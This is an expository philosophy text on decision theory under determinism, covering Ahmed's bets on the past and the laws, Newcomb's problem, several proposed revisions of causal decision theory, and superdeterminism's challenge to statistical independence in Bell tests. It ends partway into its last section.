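If an agent in a deterministic world had chosen differently under the same laws, every earlier state of the whole world would have been different too, because any state that matched exactly would have led to the same act. In classical mechanics the laws also fix earlier states from later ones, so the actual and alternative histories could never match exactly after the act either.

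This applies to the world as a whole, but a particular distant region may still be unchanged. If nothing travels faster than light, whatever fixed her act a year in advance lay within one light year of where she acts. Anything further away at that time could have been exactly the same. The zone that must contain a difference widens as we go further back, and a difference inside it can spread outward before she acts.

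Suppose someone on Mars tosses a coin a minute after the agent's choice. Light takes at least three minutes to get there from Earth, so her act can't influence the toss. On Lewis's account, the coin lands the same way whatever she does, because a miracle in her head a few seconds before the act is also too recent to affect it. On Dorr's account, microscopic differences may have reached Mars long before, and they could change how the coin lands. The toss would then be causally but not counterfactually independent of her choice.

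For most purposes this does no harm. She has no evidence that a different act would go with heads rather than tails, so the expected value of a bet on the coin is the same either way. Dorr also lets the context settle which details to hold fixed. When we ask what an electron microscope would have shown if we had aimed it slightly to the left, we can hold fixed the exact positions of the atoms under it. The large-scale past is safe on both accounts, and someone who cares how many people died in a medieval plague can treat the number as independent of her choice. (Superdeterminism goes further than determinism, since it requires hidden properties of particles to be correlated with how experimenters choose to measure them.)

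### Dependence without causation

Dorr denies that her not blinking helped to cause the past, even though the past would have been slightly different had she blinked. He points out that Lewis can't object that this dependence is causal, because Lewis's own account also includes a short stretch of altered history before the act. If a few seconds of backward dependence need not be causal, a longer stretch need not be either.

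The result is absurd if we don't let history differ for a short stretch before the choice. Suppose a man was in his kitchen from 11 until 1, and we want to know what would have happened if he had started driving to Princeton at noon. If history before noon stays exactly the same, he would have been in the kitchen until noon and then jumped instantly into the car. We would then need more miracles to keep him from being astonished and to fill the empty space he left in the kitchen.

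Even these extra miracles would not make counterfactual dependence a reliable sign of causation. Suppose a camera was filming the kitchen. If he had left at noon, a further miracle would presumably have altered the footage from 11:59 so that it showed an empty room. The footage after noon would then depend counterfactually on his not leaving, although an earlier decision to stay at home caused both the footage and his not leaving, and neither caused the other.

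This distinction matters to a causal decision theorist because it determines what she should hold fixed. If she holds fixed everything she cannot influence, that includes the past and the laws, and under determinism only one act is consistent with both. If she instead asks what would happen under each act, as Gibbard and Harper proposed, she can adopt Dorr's account and let the past vary slightly.

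But her rule may then favour an act because of a past state that the act does nothing to bring about. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws* (2021), Schwarz objects that nobody could praise her for achieving that state, so it is unclear why the state should count in the act's favour. Dorr answers that causal decision theorists naturally defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem with the counterfactual claim that, whatever is in the opaque box, they *would* get $1,000 more by taking both. He accepts that something can be causally independent of an act without being counterfactually independent of it. The two versions of the rule agree about most choices, since hardly anyone cares about the microscopic past.

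### Ahmed's bet on the past

In *Causal Decision Theory is false* (2010), the philosopher Arif Ahmed invented a case in which someone does care. Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition P, and she must take one of them. P is the claim that the world was already in a state that would cause her to take Bet 2. Suzie is certain that determinism is true, but she also believes she is free to take either bet.

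| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Bet 1 is better by $9 in both columns. If q is her probability for P, Bet 1 is worth 11q − 1 dollars and Bet 2 is worth 11q − 10. The causal rule uses the same q for both acts because she cannot influence the past, so it recommends Bet 1.

But if she takes Bet 1, the past did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She can work this out in advance. Billy could repeat the offer every day and collect a dollar each time from anyone who follows the causal rule.

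Under the evidential rule, she should take Bet 2, even if she is less than certain of determinism. Let m be the probability that the past and her choice match, whichever bet she takes. Bet 1 is worth 10 − 11m and Bet 2 is worth 11m − 10, so Bet 2 is better whenever m is above 10/11, or about 91%.

Suzie might object that two of the outcomes in the table are impossible. Under determinism she cannot win $10 or lose $10, which leaves a simple choice between losing $1 and winning $1. Ahmed replies that a causal theorist isn't entitled to delete the impossible outcomes. Using the same q for both acts gives weight to outcomes in which the past points to one bet and she takes the other. On Lewis's account, these outcomes require a miracle. She would therefore win Bet 1 or lose Bet 2 only if the laws failed, so choosing Bet 1 amounts to betting against laws she is certain will hold.

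Taking both boxes from a perfect predictor also guarantees a poor result, so a two-boxer may find this argument familiar. Ahmed thinks his case is harder to dismiss, because many sensible people believe in determinism, while only an eccentric would believe in a perfect supernatural predictor. He also reports that everyone he asked, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. This included causal theorists, who insisted that their theory agreed.

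They may have been right about the version they heard. Schwarz points out that if the past was such as to cause Suzie to take Bet 2, then she takes it. She can therefore make P false by taking Bet 1, so P is within her influence and the causal rule also recommends Bet 2. In Ahmed's more precise version, P is the claim that the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she will lower her hand, which is her signal for Bet 2.

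Schwarz thinks the word "actual" causes new trouble. Let Q be the proposition that everything is as it actually is. Betting on Q seems perfectly safe. But if someone who bets on Q had bet against it instead, something would have differed from how it actually is, so it can look as though she would have won. To avoid this trick, the bet should specify a particular set of laws and describe the past state directly.

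The prize must also depend on the ancient state itself. If Billy judges whether P is true by watching Suzie's hand, her winnings depend on something she controls, and any causal theorist would take Bet 2. With all these repairs, Schwarz finds that the case looks like Newcomb's problem, and he leans toward the dominant act. An informal poll that mixes the loose and repaired versions is therefore weak evidence against the causal rule.

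### The companion bet on the laws

Ahmed's bet on the laws is harder for a causal theorist to accept. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, present it as a decision about a scientific paper. A scientist has strong evidence for a deterministic set of laws, L, and must write a conclusion that either endorses L or denies it. She cares only about writing the truth. In McNamara's version the prize is a dollar:

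| | L is true | L is false |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse L | $1 | $0 |
| Deny L | $0 | $1 |

If she is 99% confident in L, endorsing it should be worth 99 cents and denying it 1 cent. But combining the causal rule with Lewis's account of counterfactuals gives a different result. Suppose that, given L, she thinks she is equally likely to endorse it or deny it. The possibilities are then as follows:

| Possibility | Probability | If she endorsed L | If she denied L |
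|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and she endorses it | 0.495 | $1 | $1 |
| L is true and she denies it | 0.495 | $0 | $0 |
| L is false whatever she does | 0.01 | $0 | $1 |

In the top row, L is true and she wins by endorsing it. If she had denied L, there would have been a miracle, so L would have been false and she would still have won. In the middle row, L is true and she loses by denying it. If she had endorsed L, a miracle would have made it false, and she would still have lost. The expected value of endorsing L is therefore 49.5 cents, and that of denying it is 50.5 cents. The one-cent difference comes from the 1% chance that L is false whatever she chooses. Changing how likely she thinks she is to endorse L changes both values equally, so denying L remains better by one cent.

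Under the rule, she should therefore deny something she is almost sure is true. In *Decision-making under determinism* (2014), Schwarz imagines her explaining this to a colleague. She says that she believes L, but that since she is denying it, L would have been false if she had endorsed it, so she had no way to tell the truth. Schwarz and I both agree with Ahmed that she should endorse L.

Williamson and Sandgren trace the trouble to the choice of dependency hypotheses. If the hypotheses are "L is true" and "L is false", causal decision theory recommends endorsing L. They think these are the right hypotheses to use, because everyone agrees that the agent can't influence the laws. But anyone who uses them still has to explain how the agent could have acted otherwise under the same laws and the same past, and several philosophers have revised the theory to do so.

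Dorr's account gives the intuitive answer without new columns, because the laws stay the same whatever she writes. Schwarz shows that the problem returns with a mirror-image bet. Let P now be the proposition that the early state of the universe, together with L, entails that she will lower her arm. She has excellent evidence for P, perhaps because God told her. Lowering her arm affirms P and raising it denies P. On Dorr's account, if she lowers her arm and P is true, then P would have been false had she raised it, so her denial would have been correct. The rule therefore favours denying a well-supported claim about the past. Dorr can reply that nobody gets evidence like this, and the comparison between Frank and Lavinia supports him. But she would still have no guidance if she did get such evidence.

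Schwarz then has her affirm or deny L and P together. Since L and P entail that she lowers her arm, denying them by raising it guarantees that her denial is true, while affirming them leaves some risk of error. Even an evidential decision theorist would have to recommend denial, however strong the evidence for L and P. Switching to evidential decision theory therefore avoids Ahmed's two bets but not every bet of this kind.

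### Elga's dilemma

Elga proves that no single way of supposing an act lets a causal theorist both endorse the laws in Ahmed's bet and take both boxes in a Newcomb problem that involves the same laws.

The agent can raise her hand or keep it down. Let D be a set of deterministic laws that she thinks more likely true than not. In the bet on the laws, she endorses D by raising her hand and denies D by keeping it down. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. In the Newcomb problem, she places a large value M on H being true and a further, small value T on keeping her hand down. H being true is like the million being in the opaque box, and keeping her hand down is like taking both boxes.

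Two combinations are impossible. If H and D are both true, she raises her hand, and if D is true but H is false, she keeps it down. The remaining possibilities have these probabilities when she supposes each act:

| | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

Endorsing D is right if D is true, which has probability a when she supposes that she raises her hand. Denying D is right if D is false, which has probability d + f when she supposes that she keeps it down. She therefore needs a > d + f to endorse D.

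In the Newcomb problem, raising her hand is worth M(a + b) and keeping it down is worth Md + T. Keeping it down has to be better however large M is compared with T, so d must be at least a + b. Together, the two requirements imply that a > d + f ≥ a + b + f. They can't both hold, because probabilities can't be negative and a + b + f is therefore at least a.

A related result of Elga's limits when an agent can treat both H and D as independent of her choice. If she does, supposing either act leaves their probabilities unchanged. When she supposes that she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is true, so D can be no more probable than H. When she supposes that she keeps it down, D can be true only if H is false, so D can be no more probable than not-H. H and not-H cannot both have a probability above one half, so D's probability is at most one half. An agent more than 50% confident in a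 deterministic set of laws therefore cannot treat both those laws and H as independent of her choice.

On Dorr's account, the agent would let H vary with her act and raise her hand in both problems. She could still take both boxes in an ordinary Newcomb problem, where the prediction belongs to the large-scale past. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco instead questions Elga's use of the same starting probabilities in both problems. Learning which prizes are on offer can change how likely the agent thinks she is to raise her hand, and so how likely she thinks H is. This may block the contradiction between the two problems, but the limit of one half applies within a single decision, whatever the prizes.

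### Whether the bets are real choices

Some philosophers reply that these bets are not genuine decisions, so a decision theory need not give the right answer to them. In one version, someone who is certain of determinism cannot see herself as free to take either bet. McNamara disagrees. Ahmed objects that the reply would turn any scientific evidence for determinism into evidence that causal decision theory does not apply to human beings, who would still have to decide what to do.

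Another version relies on the columns of the table. Elga reports that the decision theorist James Joyce argues that no suitable dependency hypotheses represent a bet on the past, and that Williamson and Sandgren offer a similar argument about a bet on the laws, as one option among several. The limit of one half supports both arguments, because it rules out any set of columns that makes both the laws and the relevant past independent of the act. Schwarz is tempted by a related view that there is no fact about what the agent should do.

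This reply doesn't have to rule out ordinary decisions. Under determinism, the choice to carry an umbrella depends on the remote past just as much as Suzie's bet does. But the decision table for the umbrella needs columns only for rain and no rain, and as far as the agent knows, both are compatible with either act. Difficulties arise when the prize depends on the laws or on the exact past state that fixes the agent's act.

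Ahmed tests the reply by replacing determinism with laws that involve chance. Let R be a claim about the distant past, and suppose the laws make it 80% likely that R is true if she takes Bet 2, and 80% likely that R is false if she takes Bet 1. The payoffs are now:

| | R is true | R is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$3 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$3 |

Every combination in this table is possible, so the columns don't rule out either of her acts. The causal rule still recommends Bet 1, which is better by $2 in each column. On average, people who take Bet 1 lose 20 cents (0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1) and people who take Bet 2 gain 20 cents. The reply therefore removes the certain loss in Ahmed's original case but leaves a probable one. This need not worry a committed two-boxer, who already accepts doing worse on average with a predictor who is right 80% of the time.

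The scientist's decision is a more serious test. She has to submit her paper with some conclusion, and she has excellent evidence about which conclusion is true. Someone who says that this isn't a genuine decision, or that there is no fact about what she should write, can't advise her on a question that almost everyone finds easy.

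## Choosing a rule that works under determinism

A causal decision theorist who accepts that bets on the past and the laws are real choices must change the theory. Suzie, who is certain of determinism, must take one of two bets on P, the claim that the past will lead her to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false, while Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. The original causal rule recommends Bet 1, although she is sure to lose it. It also recommends that a scientist deny laws she has excellent reason to believe. A better rule would reverse both recommendations, and most causal theorists want it to still recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

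### Crossing out what the laws forbid

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep the causal formula but remove some possibilities before applying it. They imagine Simone, who is 99% confident of H, a claim about the past. If she bets on H, she wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. She also knows that H and the laws of nature together entail that she will not bet. She may be right to think "if I bet, I would probably win a car", but she could win only in a world with different laws, so that conditional gives her no reason to bet and she should refuse.

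Their rule, selective causal decision theory, has three steps:

1. Draw the usual table, with dependency hypotheses as columns, and cross out each combination of act and column that would break a law.
2. For each act separately, set aside its crossed-out columns and scale up the probabilities of the others until they add up to one.
3. Work out each act's expected value with these new probabilities and choose the highest.

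If P is true, the laws rule out Bet 1, and if P is false, they rule out Bet 2. The only possible results are therefore losing $1 on Bet 1 and winning $1 on Bet 2, so Suzie takes Bet 2. In Newcomb's problem, she knows of no law that stops someone taking both boxes after the predictor has put the million in, so she excludes no outcomes and takes both boxes.

The rule's recommendation also depends on how much the agent doubts determinism. Suppose Suzie adds a third column for the case where nothing fixes her choice in advance. In that column, Bet 1 wins $10 and Bet 2 loses $10. If she gives the column a probability of 10% and splits the rest evenly between the other two, Bet 1 is worth $1 and Bet 2 is worth −$1. If she gives it 2% instead, Bet 1 is worth about −57 cents and Bet 2 about 57 cents. The original causal rule recommends Bet 1 in both cases.

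Some causal theorists would rather say that Suzie has no real decision to make. Sandgren and Williamson answer with a case in which each possible state of the world rules out just one of three acts. A dash marks the act that the state rules out:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | – | $0 | $0 |
| Act 2 | $10 | – | $10 |
| Act 3 | $10 | $10 | – |

Two acts are possible in each state, so the agent has a choice. The agent cannot win anything by doing Act 1, and the selective rule permits either of the others. But if doing Act 1 in State 1 would pay $100 were it possible, and the states are equally likely, the original rule values Act 1 at $33 and the others at less than $7 each.

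Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* offers another case against the "no decision" reply. A bet on determinism pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. A bet on indeterminism loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. James Joyce, who defends a version of the reply, thinks an agent who is unsure whether determinism is true should compare her options only on the assumption that it is false. On that assumption, the bet on indeterminism is better by $1, so on Joyce's view she should take it even if she is almost certain to lose $1,000,000.

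The selective rule doesn't specify how sure an agent must be before she crosses out a possibility. Suppose Suzie is 99% sure that winning Bet 1 would break a law. If crossing out requires certainty, she keeps the possibility of winning and takes Bet 1. If it requires only high confidence, she takes Bet 2, but a tiny change in confidence near the threshold can reverse her choice. Sandgren and Williamson also consider requiring knowledge, but don't settle on one answer.

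A harder problem arises when an act could either win or lose without breaking a law. Kment supposes that yesterday someone tossed a coin that lands tails 60% of the time. The agent, who is certain of determinism, can raise her arm or keep it down, and each act is a bet that pays $1:

- Raising it wins if the coin landed heads or the past determined that she would keep her arm down.
- Keeping it down wins if the coin landed tails and the past determined that she would keep her arm down.

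If she raises her arm, the past did not determine that she would keep it down, so she wins only if the coin landed heads, a 40% chance. If she keeps it down, she wins if the coin landed tails, a 60% chance. But the laws of nature allow both winning and losing under either act, so on Kment's reading the selective rule sets nothing aside. If she thinks she is equally likely to do either, then under the rule raising her arm is worth 70 cents and keeping it down is worth 30 cents.

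She could get the right answer by using a finer table, with a column for each combination of the coin and the past, and crossing out "raise" wherever the past rules it out. But Sandgren and Williamson's columns merge some of these combinations, because they record only how outcomes depend on acts. The scientist has a similar difficulty, because she could lawfully write the truth under either conclusion. Kment reports that Sandgren and Williamson accept that their rule needs further revision to handle her case.

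### Keeping both the laws and the past

On most accounts, a different choice in a deterministic world would have required either a miracle or a different past. In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow argues that the laws would still have held and the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.

He uses causal models, which consist of variables and equations for how they influence one another. To find what would have happened under a different act, we change the act and delete any equation that determined it. We hold fixed everything the act does not influence and solve the remaining equations. The causal formula then gives the act's expected value as before.

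Gallow's bet on the past differs from Suzie's. The agent is certain that the initial conditions were c, and she chooses between these bets:

| | Initial conditions were c | Initial conditions were not c |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

She should clearly take Bet A. But suppose a different choice would have required different initial conditions. Then someone who takes Bet A and wins $10 would have won $11 with Bet B, and someone who takes Bet B and wins $1 would have won nothing with Bet A. In both cases, the causal rule favours Bet B by $1. In Gallow's model, the act does not influence the initial conditions, so they stay at c whichever bet she takes, and Bet A is worth $10 while Bet B is worth $1. A similar model handles a bet on whether the laws hold. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box also stay the same whichever act the agent chooses, so the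 agent takes both boxes.

It seems to follow that, had she chosen differently, the laws and the initial conditions would both have been the same, which is impossible. Gallow blocks this step by requiring that every combination of values for a model's variables be possible. This requirement stops us from treating "she plays poker" and "she plays cards" as separate causes. It also means that no correct model can contain her choice, the laws and the initial conditions together, because the same laws and conditions rule out a different choice. His theory implies that the laws would have been the same and that the initial conditions would have been the same, but it doesn't settle whether both would have been the same together.

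He supports this with the example of someone who could have tossed a coin but did not. She could not have ensured heads, nor could she have ensured tails, but she could have ensured that the coin landed one way or the other by tossing it. So someone may lack control over each of two facts, here that the coin did not land heads and that it did not land tails, and still control whether both hold.

Schwarz, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, objects that this silence leads to odd advice. On Gallow's theory, someone confident of both the laws and the initial conditions should accept a bet on the laws and then a separate bet on the initial conditions. But if she is offered a single bet equivalent to both, the theory gives no recommendation. Schwarz asks how it could be rational to accept the parts and not the whole. He also expects two correct but partial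 models of the world to fit into a larger correct one, and Gallow's models do not. Gallow thinks it is unclear what someone should do when offered the single bet, so he does not regard such bets as counterexamples to causal decision theory.

Suzie's original bet is a further problem for the proposal. Gallow tests for influence by asking what happens in worlds not too different from ours. Whether those worlds contain small miracles or slightly different pasts makes no difference for his own bets, but it does for Suzie's. If they contain small miracles, P stays the same whichever bet she takes, and the causal rule recommends Bet 1. If they obey the laws but have different pasts, P is true in all the worlds where she takes Bet 2 and false in all those where she takes Bet 1. Her choice then counts as influencing P, and the rule recommends Bet 2. But that would mean she can influence the distant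 past, which the proposal was meant to avoid. Schwarz describes a similar case in which, by Gallow's tests, a past event would not have happened if someone had bet against it.

### Averaging the two rules

Kment thinks causal theorists have misdescribed why causation matters to a choice. In his view, an agent should take as given every fact that her decision does not affect, including the laws and the past, and ask which act is best given those facts. Under determinism, these facts are compatible with only one of her acts, and she does not know which. So she assesses each act assuming that these facts allow it.

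This amounts to a mixture of the evidential and causal rules. Call an act predetermined if the unaffected facts settle whether the agent does it. To score an act, she works out:

1. its evidential expected value, supposing that her choice is predetermined;
2. its causal expected value, supposing that it is not;
3. the average of the two, weighted by the probabilities of these suppositions given that the unaffected facts allow the act.

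As a formula, with D for "the choice is predetermined",

U(A) = P(D | A is allowed) × evidential value of A given D + P(not D | A is allowed) × causal value of A given not D.

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time, and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that her choice is predetermined. If it is, she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. If it isn't, she thinks the million is as likely to be there as not. The unaffected facts allow her to take one box if her choice is not predetermined (50%) or if they determine that she takes one box (25%). Predetermination accounts for a third of this 75%, so the evidential value gets a weight of one third rather than one half. The same weights apply to taking both boxes.

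| | Evidential value, if predetermined (weight 1/3) | Causal value, if not (weight 2/3) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $990,000 | $500,000 | $663,333 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 | $337,667 |

She should take one box, and on these figures she should do so whenever her probability of predetermination is above about 0.2%. The threshold is this low because the evidential value of taking one box is $979,000 higher, while the causal value of taking two is only $1,000 higher. Under Kment's rule, someone who is certain that her choice is not predetermined should take two boxes, but in practice few people could be so sure.

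Suzie is certain of determinism, so for her the rule reduces to the evidential one and she takes Bet 2. The scientist is 99% confident of the laws L and thinks that, given L, she is equally likely to endorse or deny it. Assuming both acts are open to her if L is false, endorsing L is worth about 98 cents and denying it about 2 cents.

The rule can also recommend denying laws that are probably true. In another of Kment's cases, the scientist knows that exactly one of these is correct:

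- L is true, and the past determines that she will deny it (60%).
- L is true, and the past determines that she will endorse it (10%).
- L is false, and she could do either (30%).

Endorsing L is incompatible with the first possibility. Setting that possibility aside leaves 10% for L and 30% for its falsity, so endorsing L has a 25% chance of being correct. Denying L is incompatible with the second possibility, and setting that one aside leaves 60% for L and 30% for its falsity, so denying L has a 33% chance of being correct. Kment's rule therefore favours denying L, even though L is 70% likely to be true. In his version her choice is no evidence about L, so the evidential rule recommends endorsing it. Kment finds his rule's verdict plausible on reflection, but anyone who judged the original scientist's case by how probable L is will probably disagree.

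Kment's rule also has to reject the usual dominance argument for taking both boxes. He allows dominance reasoning only if each column of the decision table is equally probable given that the unaffected facts allow one act and given that they allow the other. Newcomb's problem fails this test under determinism. Learning that the facts allow the agent to take only one box amounts to learning that she will do so, which makes it very likely that the million is there.

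Critics object that the rule's verdicts jump suddenly. Suppose the agent is certain that the past and the laws give her eventual act a chance of 99%, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. At each stage her choice is not strictly predetermined, so one box is worth $500,000 and both are worth $501,000. Once she is certain that the past and the laws fully determine her act, the values jump to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that the relevant probabilities change just as suddenly. Before the change, assuming that the facts allow her to take one box has no effect on the probability of the million. Afterwards, it raises that probability from 50% to 99%. This explains the jump, but someone who finds it implausible that so much depends on the last hundredth of a percent may see the explanation as a reason to doubt the assumption behind it.

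### Revising probabilities and changing contexts

Fusco keeps the causal formula and looks at the probabilities an agent brings to it. She treats the laws of nature as an extremely accurate predictor. An agent may be confident that a theory is true without having any idea what it predicts about her, because she does not know the exact initial conditions. As she becomes more inclined to raise her hand, she becomes more confident that the laws predicted she would.

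Fusco draws on Brian Skyrms's account of deliberation, in which an agent calculates the causal value of each act, leans toward the better one, revises the probability of anything her choice is evidence about, and repeats the process until her inclinations settle. With the 99% predictor, an agent equally inclined toward one box and two gives the million a probability of 50%. If she becomes 90% inclined to take both, that probability falls to 10.8%, since 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108. Taking one box is then worth $108,000 and taking both is worth $109,000. Both values are lower than they were at 50%, but taking both is still worth $1,000 more.

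This process can produce different probabilities when the prizes differ, so Fusco rejects the assumption in Elga's dilemma that the agent has the same probabilities in both problems.

Revising probabilities does not help Suzie, however. Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever probability she gives P, so the causal rule still recommends it. Revision does little more for Simone. If she would bet in every case where H is false, she becomes less confident of H as she becomes more inclined to bet. She becomes indifferent between betting and refusing only when her probability for H falls to about 0.1%, and by then she is 99.9% inclined to bet. Sandgren and Williamson object that even indifference is a mistake, since she can only lose by betting.

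McNamara also keeps the formula, but he reads its counterfactuals according to the context of the decision. He excludes backtracking readings because they do not show what an act causes, but he thinks the remaining readings also depend on context more than causal theorists have noticed.

This flexibility is useful because holding the laws fixed and letting the past vary slightly gives the right answers for Suzie and the scientist, but not in every case. Kment constructs another bet with Suzie's payoffs in which the past state is specified exactly and the question is whether the laws, given that state, lead to Bet 2. The causal rule again favours Bet 1, the sure loser, if we hold the laws fixed, but it favours Bet 2 if we hold the past fixed and let the laws vary. McNamara's theory recommends winning Ahmed's bets and taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. For such a theory to guide a choice,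 the agent must be able to tell, before she knows which act is better, what the context holds fixed. Otherwise she could defend almost any act by choosing a convenient context.

### Whether the evidential rule makes repairs unnecessary

An evidential decision theorist can say that we don't need to decide which worlds are similar to ours, or what an agent could have done in a world whose past and laws rule it out. P is certain given Bet 2 and impossible given Bet 1, so conditional probabilities alone lead Suzie to Bet 2. They also lead the scientist to endorse the laws, provided that her choice is no evidence against them.

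The evidentialist can add that the causal repairs use evidential reasoning. Kment does this openly. Sandgren and Williamson's crossing-out seems to do it covertly, because Suzie ignores winning Bet 1 exactly when taking that bet would prove that P is false. Ahmed denies that a causal theorist may ignore this outcome.

Sandgren and Williamson reply that an agent crosses out an outcome because the laws forbid it, so trying to bring it about would be futile. She forms this belief about the laws before she assesses any act, and then compares the remaining outcomes by what her acts would cause. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is strong evidence that the million is missing, but it is still possible to take both and find it, so they would leave that outcome in the table.

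Ahmed argues further that facing a predictor who is right 99% of the time is like entering a lottery with a 99% chance of facing one who is certainly right and a 1% chance of facing one who is certainly wrong. If the decision table has a column for each of these two predictors, some outcomes in each column are impossible, and crossing them out leads to taking one box, as evidential decision theory recommends. Sandgren and Williamson answer that these columns are not dependency hypotheses, since the agent's choice helps to determine whether the prediction is right.

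This defence should satisfy someone who already thinks that taking two boxes is better, but it gives a one-boxer no new reason to change her mind. The evidential rule is simpler than any of the repairs, and it handles Suzie and the scientist without special treatment. Its drawback is that it can advise against an act merely because the act is evidence of something bad, even if the act does nothing to cause it, as with harmless smoking that indicates a dangerous gene.

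In the table below, the entries for Suzie under Gallow and Fusco come from applying their methods to her bet.

| Rule | What it holds fixed | Suzie's bet | Scientist's paper | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original causal rule, with small miracles | The past until just before the act | Bet 1 | Deny the laws | Both boxes |
| Sandgren and Williamson | The same, after crossing out what the laws forbid | Bet 2 | Deny the laws, without a further revision | Both boxes |
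| Gallow | Everything the act does not influence | Bet 1 with small miracles, Bet 2 with slightly different pasts | Endorse the laws | Both boxes |
| Kment | All unaffected facts, assuming that they allow the act | Bet 2 | Endorse the laws, with exceptions | One box if certainly predetermined, both if certainly not, otherwise the weighted average |
| Fusco | What the act does not influence, with probabilities revised during deliberation | Bet 1 | Endorse the laws | Both boxes |
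| McNamara | Whatever the context requires | Bet 2 | Endorse the laws | Both boxes |
| Evidential rule | Nothing beyond what is probabilistically independent of the act | Bet 2 | Endorse the laws | One box |

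## Judging whether superdeterminism undermines independence

Even if determinism means that a different choice would have required a slightly different past, an agent rarely has any idea whether that difference would have suited her. Superdeterminism would change that for experimenters choosing which measurements to make on certain particles, because it proposes that the particles' hidden variables are correlated with those choices. Hidden variables are supposed properties, absent from quantum theory, that help to determine measurement results. Some physicists take the proposal seriously because it offers a way round a theorem that John Bell published in 1964.

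### The limit in Bell's theorem

Bell's theorem is about entangled particles, which quantum theory describes with one joint state instead of a separate state for each. In a typical test, a source sends one particle of each pair to Alice and the other to Bob. Alice and Bob each choose one of two detector settings and get a result of +1 or −1. They are so far apart that a light signal sent when either makes a choice cannot reach the other before both results are in.

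Suppose that hidden variables fix in advance the result each particle would give on each setting. For one pair, let a and a′ be the results for Alice's two settings, and b and b′ the results for Bob's. Suppose too that the experiment is local, which here means that neither person's setting affects the other's result. A limit then follows by simple algebra:

1. Take the total ab + ab′ + a′b − a′b′ and rewrite it as a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′).
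2. If b and b′ are the same, b − b′ is 0 and b + b′ is +2 or −2. If they are opposite, b + b′ is 0 and b − b′ is +2 or −2.
3. Only one bracket therefore contributes, and multiplying it by a or a′ can change only its sign. The total is always +2 or −2.
4. No average of such totals can be more than 2.

This is the CHSH limit, named after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, who published it in 1969.

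Quantum theory allows a larger value. For particles in the singlet state, a common kind of entangled pair, spin measurements along two directions have an average product of minus the cosine of the angle between them. If Alice chooses between 0° and 90°, and Bob between 225° and 135°, three of the four combinations are 135° apart, and each has an average product of 0.707. The fourth, a′b′, is 45° apart and has an average product of −0.707. Subtracting it from the sum of the other three gives 4 × 0.707, or 2√2, which is about 2.83.

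Experiments have measured values above 2, in agreement with quantum theory, so at least one assumption behind the limit must be false, as Vervoort explains in *Bell's Theorem* (2012). He thinks most physicists probably give up the hidden variables. Others keep them and give up locality, as in Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic theory in which a wave guides the particles. A superdeterminist keeps both hidden variables and locality, and gives up an assumption that does not appear in the algebra above.

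### Where statistical independence enters

The algebra uses all four results for the same pair, but nobody can observe all four, because Alice and Bob can each use only one setting at a time. Experimenters instead average ab over the pairs they measured with one combination of settings, ab′ over other pairs, and so on, and then put the four averages together. This works only if the four groups of pairs have the same mix of hidden variables. Statistical independence is the assumption that they do. In symbols, with λ for the hidden variables and x and y for Alice's and Bob's settings,

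P(λ|x,y) = P(λ).

Without this assumption, each average may come from a different population of particles, so there is no single set of pairs whose totals must all be +2 or −2.

A model from Hall (2010), in *Local deterministic model of singlet state correlations*, makes the limit disappear. In a simple version of it there are four kinds of pair:

| Kind of pair | a | a′ | b | b′ | Product nobody ever measures on it |
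|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + | a′b′ |
| 2 | + | − | + | + | a′b |
| 3 | + | + | + | − | ab′ |
| 4 | + | − | − | + | ab |

Every kind obeys the limit, with a total of exactly 2. For kind 1, all four products are +1, so the total is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1. To reach 4, a pair would need ab, ab′ and a′b to be +1 and a′b′ to be −1. Each kind has one product with the wrong sign, and that is the product nobody ever measures on it. Alice and Bob therefore observe a total of 4, although nothing travels between them and the hidden variables fixed every result in advance. (Reversing all the signs in a row leaves its products unchanged, so the individual results can still look random.)

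Quantum theory allows a total of at most 2√2, which is less than 4. Baas and Le Bihan (2020), in *What does the world look like according to superdeterminism?*, point out that a superdeterministic theory would have to explain why experiments do not exceed 2√2. Quantum theory explains this limit, but giving up statistical independence does not by itself impose any limit below 4.

### How little dependence is enough

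A much weaker correlation is enough to reach 2√2. Hall adds a fifth kind of pair that gives +1 on every setting and can occur with any combination. If the fifth kind makes up 58.6% of the pairs under each combination, and the three permitted kinds make up 13.8% each, the total is 2√2. The mixes of pairs under any two combinations then overlap by about 86%, so Hall describes the model as giving up 14% of measurement independence. He also presents a model that gives up the same amount and matches every spin correlation of the singlet state.

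We can also measure the dependence by mutual information, the number of bits we learn about one thing by learning another. If the hidden variables fixed which of two equally likely settings Alice would use, and gave no information about Bob's, the mutual information would be one bit. Barrett and Gisin (2010), in *How much measurement independence is needed in order to demonstrate nonlocality?*, prove that one bit is enough to reproduce all these singlet correlations, however many settings Alice and Bob have. Bob's setting can even remain independent of the hidden variables.

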